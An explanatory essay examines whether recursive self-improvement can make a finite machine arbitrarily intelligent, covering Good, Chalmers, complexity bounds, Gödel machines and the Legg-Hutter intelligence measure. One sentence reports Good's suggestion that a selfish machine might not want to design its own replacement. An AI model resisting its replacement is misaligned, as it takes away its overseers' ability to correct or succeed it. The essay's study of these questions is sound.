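# Can a finite machine become arbitrarily intelligent, and what limits rapid self-improvement?

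## What it means for a finite machine to grow without limit

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or builds its successor, and the improved system then does the next round. If every round makes the next one easier, machine intelligence might grow faster and faster until it is far above the human level. This is called an intelligence explosion. The idea dates from the 1960s and was a thought experiment for decades, but AI now does part of the work of building AI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives two small examples of this. An AI system found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and AI systems have helped write code for newer ones.

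People often confuse how far this process could go with how fast it could go. Any real machine has finite memory, speed and power, so there is a limit on what it can do at any given moment. This doesn't imply that there is a level of intelligence no machine ever passes, because the limit could change over time and eventually rise past any given level.

### Finite at every moment

Write A(t) for the machine's ability at time t, and compare two statements:

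- For every time t, there is a number B such that A(t) is at most B.
- There is a number B such that, for every time t, A(t) is at most B.

The order of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is" determines whether a statement describes a changing bound or a permanent one. "For every time, there is a number that capability does not exceed" allows a different bound at each moment, so next year's may be a thousand times this year's. Putting "there is a number" first means that the same bound applies at all times. Only this permanent bound is a ceiling, a level that capability never exceeds however long the process runs. The whole numbers, for example, are each finite, but there is no largest. A machine whose ability went 1, 2, 3 and so on, a step a day, would likewise be finite every day but have no ceiling.

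The standard example from computer science is the Turing machine, the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a device with finitely many internal states and rules that reads and writes one square at a time on an endless tape. The tape starts out blank except for a finite portion, and each step changes at most one square, so the written part is always finite. Yet no fixed length of tape is enough for every computation. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing machines* (1998) calls this a "potentially infinite tape". The machine never uses infinitely many squares at once, but it needs another whenever it reaches the end.

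A machine can use ever more memory without becoming more intelligent. One of the sample Turing machine programs in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, using more and more tape but never doing anything cleverer. Turing machines therefore show that a machine can be finite at each moment and still grow without limit, but they leave open whether its intelligence can keep growing.

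The extra tape has to be made of something, and some functions that a Turing machine can compute in theory would take more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. Ord remarks that if memory and inputs stay within some finite size, a Turing machine can do no more than a look-up table, which is a list of every possible question with its answer beside it. If accessible matter is finite, there is presumably some B after all, and the important question is whether it is just above human ability or vastly beyond it.

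### Good's argument, and the step that repeats

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the classic reason for thinking that machines could climb a long way. His first version, which Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, told in a few paragraphs, begins with a lizard. If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then at many times the expense they could probably build one with that of a baby, and for a little more money, a baby Newton. They could educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected an "explosive" development in science at that point, and a footnote explains the word: far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science. Nothing in it is infinite. He also considered a "ceiling", by which he meant that machines might stay enormously useful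 and yet uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. He thought the odds were against it. (He also guessed that all this would come to pass in 1978.)

The famous version came three years later, when Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
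2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from the definition, but it gives only one round of improvement. Step 4 requires many rounds, with each machine building a better one. Ord calls this repetition implicit in Good's argument, and Good nearly states it in his abstract, where all later machines come from ultraintelligent designers. But Good gives no reason to think that the gains stay large from round to round.

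In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stated the missing step explicitly. Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Chalmers's key premise is that for every n, if AIₙ exists, it will create an AIₙ₊₁ significantly more intelligent than itself, unless something such as a disaster, a ban or lack of interest prevents it. Enough of these steps lead to superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as a system at least as far beyond the best human mind as that mind is beyond a mouse. The word "significantly" is as important to the argument as "for every n", which makes the step repeat. Chalmers supports the premise with the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

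He regards this thesis as the most promising place to attack the argument, and he names several ways it could be false. There might be upper limits on intelligence. More intelligent systems might not be better designers. Or returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case, every machine would be better than its maker and improvement would never stop, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

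Shrinking gains don't always produce a ceiling, though. Suppose the first generation adds 1 point to a score, the next adds 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. These gains also approach zero, but their sum eventually passes any given number. So whether there is a ceiling depends on how quickly the gains shrink.

Chalmers's fallback is that the thesis needn't hold indefinitely. It could hold for a hundred generations and then fail, provided that a hundred were enough to reach superintelligence. On that reading, Good's argument doesn't require unlimited growth, and a ceiling would be an objection only if it were too low to allow superintelligence.

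### How high and how fast

Growth without limit can be much slower than growth toward a ceiling. The function A(t) = log(1 + t), with the natural logarithm, eventually passes any level, but it takes about e^1000 units of time, a number with 435 digits, to reach 1,000. The function A(t) = 1000(1 − e^−t) never reaches 1,000, but it gets 99.9% of the way there in about seven units, when the logarithm is only at roughly 2. People would therefore have much more reason to worry about a machine whose ability followed the second curve.

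With two more functions for the remaining cases, all starting from zero, the possibilities look like this:

| | No ceiling | Ceiling at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | e^t − 1 passes 1,000 after about 7 units | 1000(1 − e^−t) gets 99.9% of the way in about 7 units |
| **Slow** | log(1 + t) reaches 1,000 after about e^1000 units | 1000(1 − e^(−t/1,000,000)) gets 99.9% of the way in about 7 million units |

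Rapid growth is poor evidence of growth without limit. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) illustrates this with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, growing exponentially or even faster for much of the century. A well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026, but the projection Thorstad cites has it leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad objects that defenders of the intelligence explosion need rapid growth to last while intelligence rises by several powers of ten, and that even a real early spurt doesn't show that it will.

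That is a fair demand, and it counts against anyone who infers from fast early growth that the final level will be high, but it doesn't show that the final level will be low. Population growth slowed while the population was still within a small multiple of its starting size, and nobody has a comparable measurement for machine intelligence.

A ceiling on capability doesn't rule out an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a simple model. Let x be the level of capability and X the limit of what a research field has to offer. In the model, further progress gets harder at a rate of β/(X − x), where β is a positive constant. Far below X this resistance is mild, and progress can amplify itself for a while if the self-improvement loop is strong enough. As x nears X, the resistance grows without bound, and if the gain from each round stays bounded,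 the self-amplification must eventually stop. X is specific to a particular way of doing research, and a major scientific advance may move it.

Terminology has hidden some of this. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, keeps two terms apart: an intelligence explosion is a rapid increase far beyond the human level, while an intelligence singularity is infinite intelligence in finite time. Hardly anyone defends the singularity as a forecast. Chalmers says outright that physics forbids it, and then argues that speed and intelligence might still go to the limits of what is physically possible, which human brains are unlikely to be near. Ord is more cautious about the stopping point. An explosion could stall well short of the limits of intelligence itself because silicon chips, or neural networks, or the available training data had given all they could. (The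 equations that pass every finite level before a fixed date, which Ord calls singular growth, are a modelling matter of their own.)

### What stays fixed and what may grow

A Turing machine has a finite set of states, but its memory has no fixed limit because its tape can always be extended. An AI system has no guarantee of more memory, so how far it can grow depends heavily on whether it can acquire more hardware.

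Hutter distinguishes inward from outward explosions. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer, until it is the best computer that matter can make. In an outward explosion, more and more matter is turned into computers, until the accessible supply runs out. Both have limits, though the limits may differ enormously. Hutter also thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible in a society of software minds with fixed total computing power, even if their algorithms improve, but he doesn't prove this.

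If all the extra computing power goes into running more minds, no individual mind becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might, just as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter finds it unclear how that would scale.

The word "machine" could mean a single system that improves itself or a line of systems, each of which builds its successor and hands over to it. Good noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He also thought that if several machines communicated closely enough, whether they were one or many would be a matter of definition. The question of a ceiling is easier to answer for a line of successors. The earlier quantifier point applies to generations as well as moments, since every member of the line can have a fixed size and a fixed limit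 while the limits rise from one member to the next with no single bound over them all.

The test used to measure improvement can also be fixed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and divides the field on this basis. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed outside test, and it converges. Open-ended self-improvement also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement, and in principle it need not converge. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind, so their successes are good evidence that machines can improve themselves but rather weak evidence about how far they could go.

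### Three loops and a common unit

The routes by which AI could improve AI differ in what they leave fixed. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops:

- In the **software loop**, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods that produce better AI. It can run on the chips that already exist.
- In the **chip technology loop**, AI improves the design of chips and the processes for making them, so that the same number of factories turns out more computing power.
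- In the **chip production loop**, AI and robots build more factories and more chips, from mining the raw materials onwards.

The software loop on its own is close to Hutter's case of fixed computing power. Davidson and his co-authors are less dismissive of it than Hutter, and put the chance that it could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about one half. The chip production loop is an outward expansion in Hutter's sense. The loops also take different amounts of time. Training a new leading model takes around three months, getting new chip technology into factories and making a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. The time one cycle of a loop takes, called its generation time, slows growth however large each improvement is.

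The usual unit for comparing the loops is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so it covers both more hardware and better software. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, if a new training method reaches the same capability with a tenth of the computing power, a developer who keeps the same chips has, in effect, ten times as many. The multiplication is a simplification, because the gain from better software can depend on scale. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger.

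Gains in effective compute are usually given in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million, and thirteen are a factor of ten trillion. Davidson and colleagues estimate that in recent years, every three orders of magnitude of effective compute have produced one jump in capability as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. This relationship was observed in the recent past and could change.

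Effective compute also measures the resources that go into a system, not the intelligence that results. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current designs good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer. On other tasks, performance may level off however much computing power is available.

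## Proofs about machines of fixed size

A machine that can never get more hardware can improve only up to a limit. A short counting argument proves this.

### Counting the programs

A memory of N bits can be in 2^N different states, since each bit is either 0 or 1. A program and its data have to fit in the memory, so the machine can start from at most 2^N different programs. Under any measure of ability that gives every program a score, at least one of these finitely many programs has the highest score, and no amount of rewriting on that machine will produce a better one.

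One megabyte, less than many phone photos take up, is 8,000,000 bits, which allows 2^(8,000,000) programs. That number has about 2.4 million digits, while the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

On fixed hardware, Chalmers's premise that every system builds a significantly better one must eventually fail, because a chain of ever-better programs can't be longer than the list of programs the machine can hold. But the chain could still be enormous, and his fallback needed only about a hundred generations. Running time has a similar limit. A deterministic machine with N bits of memory and no input must return to an earlier state within 2^N steps, and then it repeats itself forever. At a billion billion steps a second, a one-megabyte machine could run for about 10^(2.4 million) seconds before that happened.

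The count doesn't show how high the ceiling is. The proof holds whether the best one-megabyte program is a mediocre chess player or outdoes people at everything. A separate reason to expect a high ceiling is that humans were the first animals on Earth able to do science, and it would be a strange coincidence if the first were also the best possible. This is a decent argument but not a proof, and it doesn't establish how much memory the better minds would need.

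### How much a sealed machine can add to itself

A different argument establishes a limit on how fast a machine can gain information. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have very low complexity, while a million coin flips almost always have a complexity of about a million bits. Changing the programming language changes these figures by at most a fixed amount.

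A sealed machine runs a deterministic program p and receives no input. Running p for t steps and printing the result reproduces everything in the machine's memory at that point, including any successor that p has written. The complexity of the memory's contents is therefore at most the length of p, plus the number of bits needed to write down t, plus a constant. Writing down t takes about log₂ t bits, or at most log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t + 1 with a standard code.

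A machine that runs at a billion billion steps a second for 30,000 years takes about 10^30 steps. By the formula, describing t takes at most 114 bits, so the machine's contents end up at most 114 bits (plus the constant) more complex than the program it started with. That is about as much information as 14 characters of plain text. Doubling the running time raises this limit by roughly one bit.

If the memory can expand, this logarithmic growth can continue without limit. Even a program that only counts can grow this way, because most large numbers have no description much shorter than their own digits. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy (2015) reports Mahoney's version of the argument, which uses generations instead of steps. The nth program in a self-improving line has complexity of at most order log n, and Yampolskiy infers that such a line could gain very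 little knowledge in practice.

That inference needs a link between complexity and ability, since a counter grows more complex without getting any cleverer. Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, supplied one. Legg studied predictors, which are programs that read the beginning of a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, its guesses are always right. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and argued as follows:

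1. For any predictor p, there is a sequence that p always gets wrong. To make it, run p, write down the opposite of its guess, and repeat.
2. The recipe for this sequence is p plus a few fixed instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p.
3. Suppose p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence from step 1 must then have a complexity above n, so p itself must have a complexity of at least about n.

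Legg also constructed predictors that reach this limit, whose complexity is n plus a term of order log n. So the simplest program that can learn everything up to level n has a complexity of about n.

Together, the two results mean that a sealed machine can raise its level n only logarithmically with running time. In the example, 30,000 years of work would raise it by about 114 bits at most, ignoring constants. Whether this is slow depends partly on the unit. Each extra bit doubles the number of programs that could be generating the sequence, so the number of programs the machine can handle might grow roughly in proportion to its running time.

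A more serious problem with using these results as a limit on intelligence is that Legg's theorem is about predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some level of complexity, including the one designed to defeat them. A useful machine doesn't have to do that. Legg points out that a predictor that always guesses 0 learns some sequences of arbitrarily high complexity, those that begin with a long random string and then continue with zeros forever. A slightly better predictor can learn any repeating pattern, however complicated.

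Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how much computation is needed to produce something. The rules of checkers fit on a page, and a short program could work out the best move in every position and store the answers in a table. The table would have very low complexity, because the rules and a few lines of search code are enough to generate it. A sealed machine could therefore go from knowing only the rules to playing perfectly while its complexity barely changed. Much of what people want from a more intelligent machine is for it to find consequences of things they already know. Legg's argument still applies to measures that count time or memory, so a machine on fixed hardware can't predict everything that somewhat larger machines could produce, but this too is a worst-case result.

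Unlike the sealed machine, real AI systems take in data from the world. Each bit can add up to one bit of complexity, so a gigabit connection can add more complexity in a microsecond than the sealed machine gained in 30,000 years. Random bits add complexity just as quickly. They are only noise at first, but a machine can try random changes and keep the ones that work, as evolution does. Extra hardware also helps, because blank memory raises the limit from the counting argument, even though it contains almost no information, and faster chips run more steps per year.

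Experience with language models fits this picture loosely. Chen and colleagues found that training a model on its own output works for code and mathematics, where something outside the model can check the answers, and that it degrades where no such check exists. A proof checker provides a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones, but it is a short program and adds hardly any information in Kolmogorov's sense, so this finding isn't direct evidence for the complexity bound.

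### A machine that waits for a proof

One answer to the problem of telling good changes from bad ones is to demand a mathematical proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a machine on paper that works this way. Its initial software has two parts. One deals with the world by any ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for what the machine should maximize. The utility function takes the cost of computing into account. The machine then improves itself like this:

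1. The searcher produces candidate rewrites of the software, together with attempted proofs.
2. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now gives a higher expected utility than leaving the software alone.
3. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The proof must show that rewriting the software now is better than leaving it alone, which includes continuing the search and perhaps finding something better later. This guards against taking a small improvement and missing a larger one. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms, resources and initial search strategy.

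This guarantee covers any rewrite the machine makes, but it doesn't ensure that the machine will make one. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that in any consistent formal system of this kind that is strong enough for arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved. So some rewrites might help even though the axioms aren't enough to prove that they would, and the machine would never make them, even with unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber accepts this, and adds that for some contrived environments and goals the machine would never find a provably useful rewrite. With limited time and memory, it would also miss improvements whose proofs are too long to find.

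Legg's paper suggests that the loss could be large. Powerful predictors have to be complex, and Legg shows that incompleteness hinders the mathematical analysis of predictors beyond a moderate level of complexity. The most powerful rewrites may therefore be among the hardest to prove anything about.

Schmidhuber replies that these restrictions shouldn't worry us, because humans can't do much without a proof either. This isn't very convincing, since engineers constantly adopt changes that they have tested but can't prove to be improvements. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that the builders of practical self-improving systems have also given up proofs in favor of statistical estimates and benchmark scores. They also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible modification, whether it is an improvement, so a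 practical system must sometimes accept a bad change or pass up a good one. Incompleteness limits how far a machine can improve without risk, and a machine that tolerates some risk can go further.

### Problems that stay hard

Even a perfect self-improver would face tasks at which intelligence stops helping. Yampolskiy mentions two extremes. One is checkers, which researchers have completely solved, so no future machine can play it better than their solution. The other is problems that no program can solve, such as determining for every program whether it will ever stop. The difficult cases are in between, where a solution exists but the computation needed to find it may grow extremely fast with the size of the problem.

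The best-known question about such cases is whether P equals NP. As Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) explains, P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can *check* a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. One NP problem is whether some round trip through a given set of cities is shorter than 1,000 miles. Anyone can add up the distances on a proposed route, but nobody has an efficient method that always finds a short enough route when one exists.

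Yampolskiy assumes that P and NP differ and concludes that some classes of problems can only ever be solved approximately, and that better solutions will come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence.

The assumption is still unproved. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 3, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that he believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". But according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a series of AI results in November made Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, feel for the first time that a proof might not be far off.

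Even if P ≠ NP, Yampolskiy's conclusion doesn't follow. P ≠ NP would mean that no algorithm is efficient on every instance of certain problems. As Fortnow notes, programs could still work well on the instances people care about. (Conversely, P = NP might be true only because of an algorithm too slow to use.) For example, in March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. Within three months, researchers had shown that no route could be even a hundredth of a percent shorter. Proving that Helsgaun's route was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer. People who only needed a good route could have used his without waiting for the proof. Better algorithms, as well as faster computers, can improve approximate solutions.

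Another hardness conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, recently turned out to be false. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. The hypothesis held that, in the worst case, the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of studies relied on it, as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports, until AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it in October 2026. OpenAI's algorithm counts all the solutions in subexponential time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

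This is a good reason to be wary of any ceiling that rests on an unproved conjecture, but it has made no difference to real computing so far. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables, which no computer could store. P versus NP also remains open, because a subexponential running time can still grow faster than any polynomial.

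Some limits do have proofs. The determinant and the permanent are nearly identical formulas that add up products of entries from an n × n grid of numbers. The determinant gives half of the products a minus sign, which makes it easy to compute. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which implies that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a polynomial number of steps, however intelligent the machine. But the limit could be mild at realistic sizes. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the minimum number of steps in Anthropic's proof as 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), where Ω means that the exponent includes an unspecified constant factor. If that constant were 1, the minimum for a million-by-million grid would be only about n^2.7. The result doesn't settle P versus NP, since ordinary programs may be able to do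 much more than add and multiply.

A second proved limit concerns matrix multiplication, which AI systems perform constantly. The textbook method for two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* describes two OpenAI results from the autumn of 2026: algorithms whose exponent comes arbitrarily close to 2.25, and a proof that no exact algorithm can have a lower one. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the precise minimum as n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions.

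For matrices with 10,000 rows, the textbook method needs a trillion multiplications and the minimum is 500 million. So no AI system, however intelligent, could cut the number of multiplications in this operation by more than a factor of 2,000. But it might redesign itself to need fewer or smaller matrices, or to use approximate answers, and the theorem doesn't limit those savings.

### Can a program outdo itself?

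Yampolskiy's other arguments are about self-reference, and the boldest is a proof by contradiction that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve some problem X. If it rewrites itself and then solves X, the rewriting was part of how it solved X. So the original program could solve X all along, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument depends on treating what a program could eventually do as something it can do now. By the same reasoning, a baby who will one day learn calculus can already do calculus. People who worry about self-improvement care about what a machine can do in an hour or a year, and a rewrite can change that enormously, even though a sealed program can't produce anything that running it wouldn't produce. The argument also leaves out anything the program learns from the world along the way.

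He also argues that a system can't fully model itself, because the model would take up all its memory and leave no room for the results, and any memory added to hold them would need modeling too. Yet a program can contain a complete description of itself without an infinite regress. John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine had a working part and a tape that described it. The machine used the tape twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. Zhang and colleagues use a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene to construct a program that simulates its own code inside a virtual machine. Such a program can't find out what it will do without doing the computation, but it can inspect its code and test a modified copy.

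Von Neumann also thought that machines below a critical size could build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could build more complex ones, possibly in an "explosive" way. This is compatible with Yampolskiy's remark that a Turing machine can't output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity, because by complexity von Neumann meant what a machine can do, and that can rise while algorithmic complexity stays almost constant. The limit on algorithmic complexity is a theorem, apart from the logarithmic term, but von Neumann never defined his kind of complexity exactly, and his threshold is only a suggestive idea.

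Understanding a mind may also take more intelligence than the mind has. A squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain, and Yampolskiy suggests that a system might lose the ability to understand itself as it grew more complex. This might slow progress, but improvement doesn't always require understanding. Evolution produced human brains without any understanding of how they work, and people keep building better neural networks although, according to Fortnow, researchers have no real idea why they are as powerful as they are.

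The danger of accumulating errors is harder to dismiss. A bug that does no visible harm can pass from one generation to the next, and later generations can add more until the system fails or starts to misjudge its successors. No theorem shows that this must happen. It depends on how good the tests are, and Yampolskiy points out that nobody knows how to test for intelligence far above the human level. It also isn't obvious what such a test should reward, for example whether a program that is better at chess is more intelligent than one that is better at poker. The counting argument guarantees that there is a best program for any given measure, but which program is best may depend on the measure.

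## Whether the scale of intelligence has a top

A single measure covering every task might show whether intelligence has a maximum. Computer scientists have proposed such a measure, and it has a maximum. But that maximum depends partly on how they chose to assign the numbers, and several well-known arguments about an intelligence explosion depend on the same kind of choice.

### One score for every task

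Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They formalize this with an agent that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, someone tosses two coins each cycle, and the agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses the number of heads.

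The agent's overall score, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is a sum over every environment μ in a set E:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that its rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent earns on average in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
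- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, which is low for simple environments. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves it.

E has infinitely many members, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favor the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests use the same principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers followed by 58.

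The weights add up to at most 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent earns half the possible reward in two environments with complexities of 2 and 3 bits, and nothing elsewhere. It scores ½ × (1/4 + 1/8), or about 0.19. A specialist that earns the full reward in one 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it could only play chess, which takes far more than 10 bits to describe.

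On Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, a program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher than Deep Blue. It would score higher still if it remembered more of its history or planned further ahead. In another of their examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none, but sliding down after the climb gives about 16 times the reward of resting. An agent that considers only the next reward will almost never climb.

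AIXI, an agent Hutter had described earlier, has the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment in E that fits its experience so far, weights them by simplicity, works through all possible futures, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because no program can calculate K in every case. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses this scale, as a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI.

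### What kind of top this is

The scale stops at 1 because Legg and Hutter limited the total reward in every environment to 1, and a weighted average of such scores can't exceed 1 either. That limit comes from their definition and is not a discovery about intelligence. AIXI's position at the top is more informative, because AIXI would still be the best agent if someone renumbered the scale.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar argument in *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*, a transcript of a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks that for any goal there is a best way to respond to every possible observation, so in that sense intelligence has an upper bound. But responding this way would almost certainly involve simulating every universe the agent might be in. He guesses that this would be at least exponentially slow, so nothing in the physical universe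 could reach the bound.

Machines can still get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. A finite table of AIXI's actions for the first thousand cycles would match AIXI for that long, and a larger table would match it for longer. Such a table exists, though nobody knows how to fill it in. As Hutter notes, a computable agent never reaches the maximum, so for every machine there is a possible machine with a higher score. This fits the counting argument for machines of fixed size. The best possible score rises as memory grows, by amounts that eventually shrink toward zero.

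A more serious problem is that K depends somewhat on the programming language, and a difference of even 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter knew this could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the language was simple. Hutter later became more pessimistic. Leike and Hutter (2015) examined unlucky and adversarial choices of language in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* and concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". For example, a language with a one-symbol command for chess would make chess one of the simplest environments, so Deep Blue would score highly.

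*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without some weighting of the environments, though, there is no single score and perhaps no single best agent. Computers can only approximate the measure, so, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, it doesn't lead directly to a practical test.

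### Noughts and crosses, chess and the open world

Hutter asked in 2012 whether an upper limit on intelligence would make an intelligence explosion impossible. He first considered a world that contains only noughts and crosses. Programs easily learn a strategy that never loses, and after that nobody can play more intelligently, however fast computers become, so an intelligence explosion can't happen in this world.

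Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game and assume that both sides always choose their best move. This search would take far too long in practice, so chess programs can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

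Now let perfect play have an intelligence of I = 1, and suppose that at time t the best program has an intelligence of t. It approaches 1 as t approaches 1, and nothing explodes. But someone could choose to report 1/(1 − I) instead:

| Time t | Intelligence I | Rescaled score 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

The rescaled score passes every finite level before t = 1, although every program plays the same moves as before. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a gain of 0.001 seems tiny wherever it occurs.

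That is reasonable for chess, but rescaling the score isn't always a trick. If I is the chance of getting a task right, 1/(1 − I) is the average number of tasks up to and including the first mistake. A worker who gets each step right 90% of the time has about 1 chance in 38,000 of finishing a hundred-step job without an error. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. For anyone who needs long jobs done, the rescaled score is more useful. Hutter similarly concedes that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which survives or gains power, much as split seconds decide races.

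The real world is much richer than chess, and Hutter thinks that its scale of intelligence may be unbounded, though he can't show that it is. He also can't say where people are on the Υ scale. He doubts, but doesn't rule out, that we are already close to the best possible at achieving our goals. Legg and Hutter had been equally unsure about this, since much of the human brain is specialized for information from human senses and might do poorly in unfamiliar environments.

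We might not learn much even from a good estimate of our Υ score, because any single environment as complicated as the real world has an extremely small weight in the score. Two agents could achieve vastly different things in the real world and still have nearly the same score.

### Faster or more intelligent

A machine can also become faster without becoming more intelligent. Hutter calls a rapid increase in computing resources a speed explosion, and argues that it needn't produce an intelligence explosion. His clearest case is a society of software minds in a simulated world. If the minds and their world speed up together, the inhabitants make the same decisions as before, only sooner, and notice only that events outside seem to slow down.

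Speeding up only the agent, by contrast, gives it longer to think about each observation. This should lead to better decisions, but there may be a limit to how much any agent can work out from limited information. Speeding up only the environment gives the agent more information for each action and less time to think about it.

The Υ formula has no term for speed. The environment waits for the agent's next action, so a machine that takes a century over each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves instantly. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) repeats an example from the computer scientist Toby Walsh that supports distinguishing speed from intelligence: a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

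Thinking faster wouldn't let a dog learn chess, but it could make an agent that can already do science much more capable. Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. He says it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. Many algorithms also give better answers when they have more time, so a faster computer may make a better decision when there is a deadline. Chalmers suggests separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms, then stipulating which count as intelligence. That seems sensible, since such a being would affect people in the same way whatever they called it.

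### Do the gains stay proportionate?

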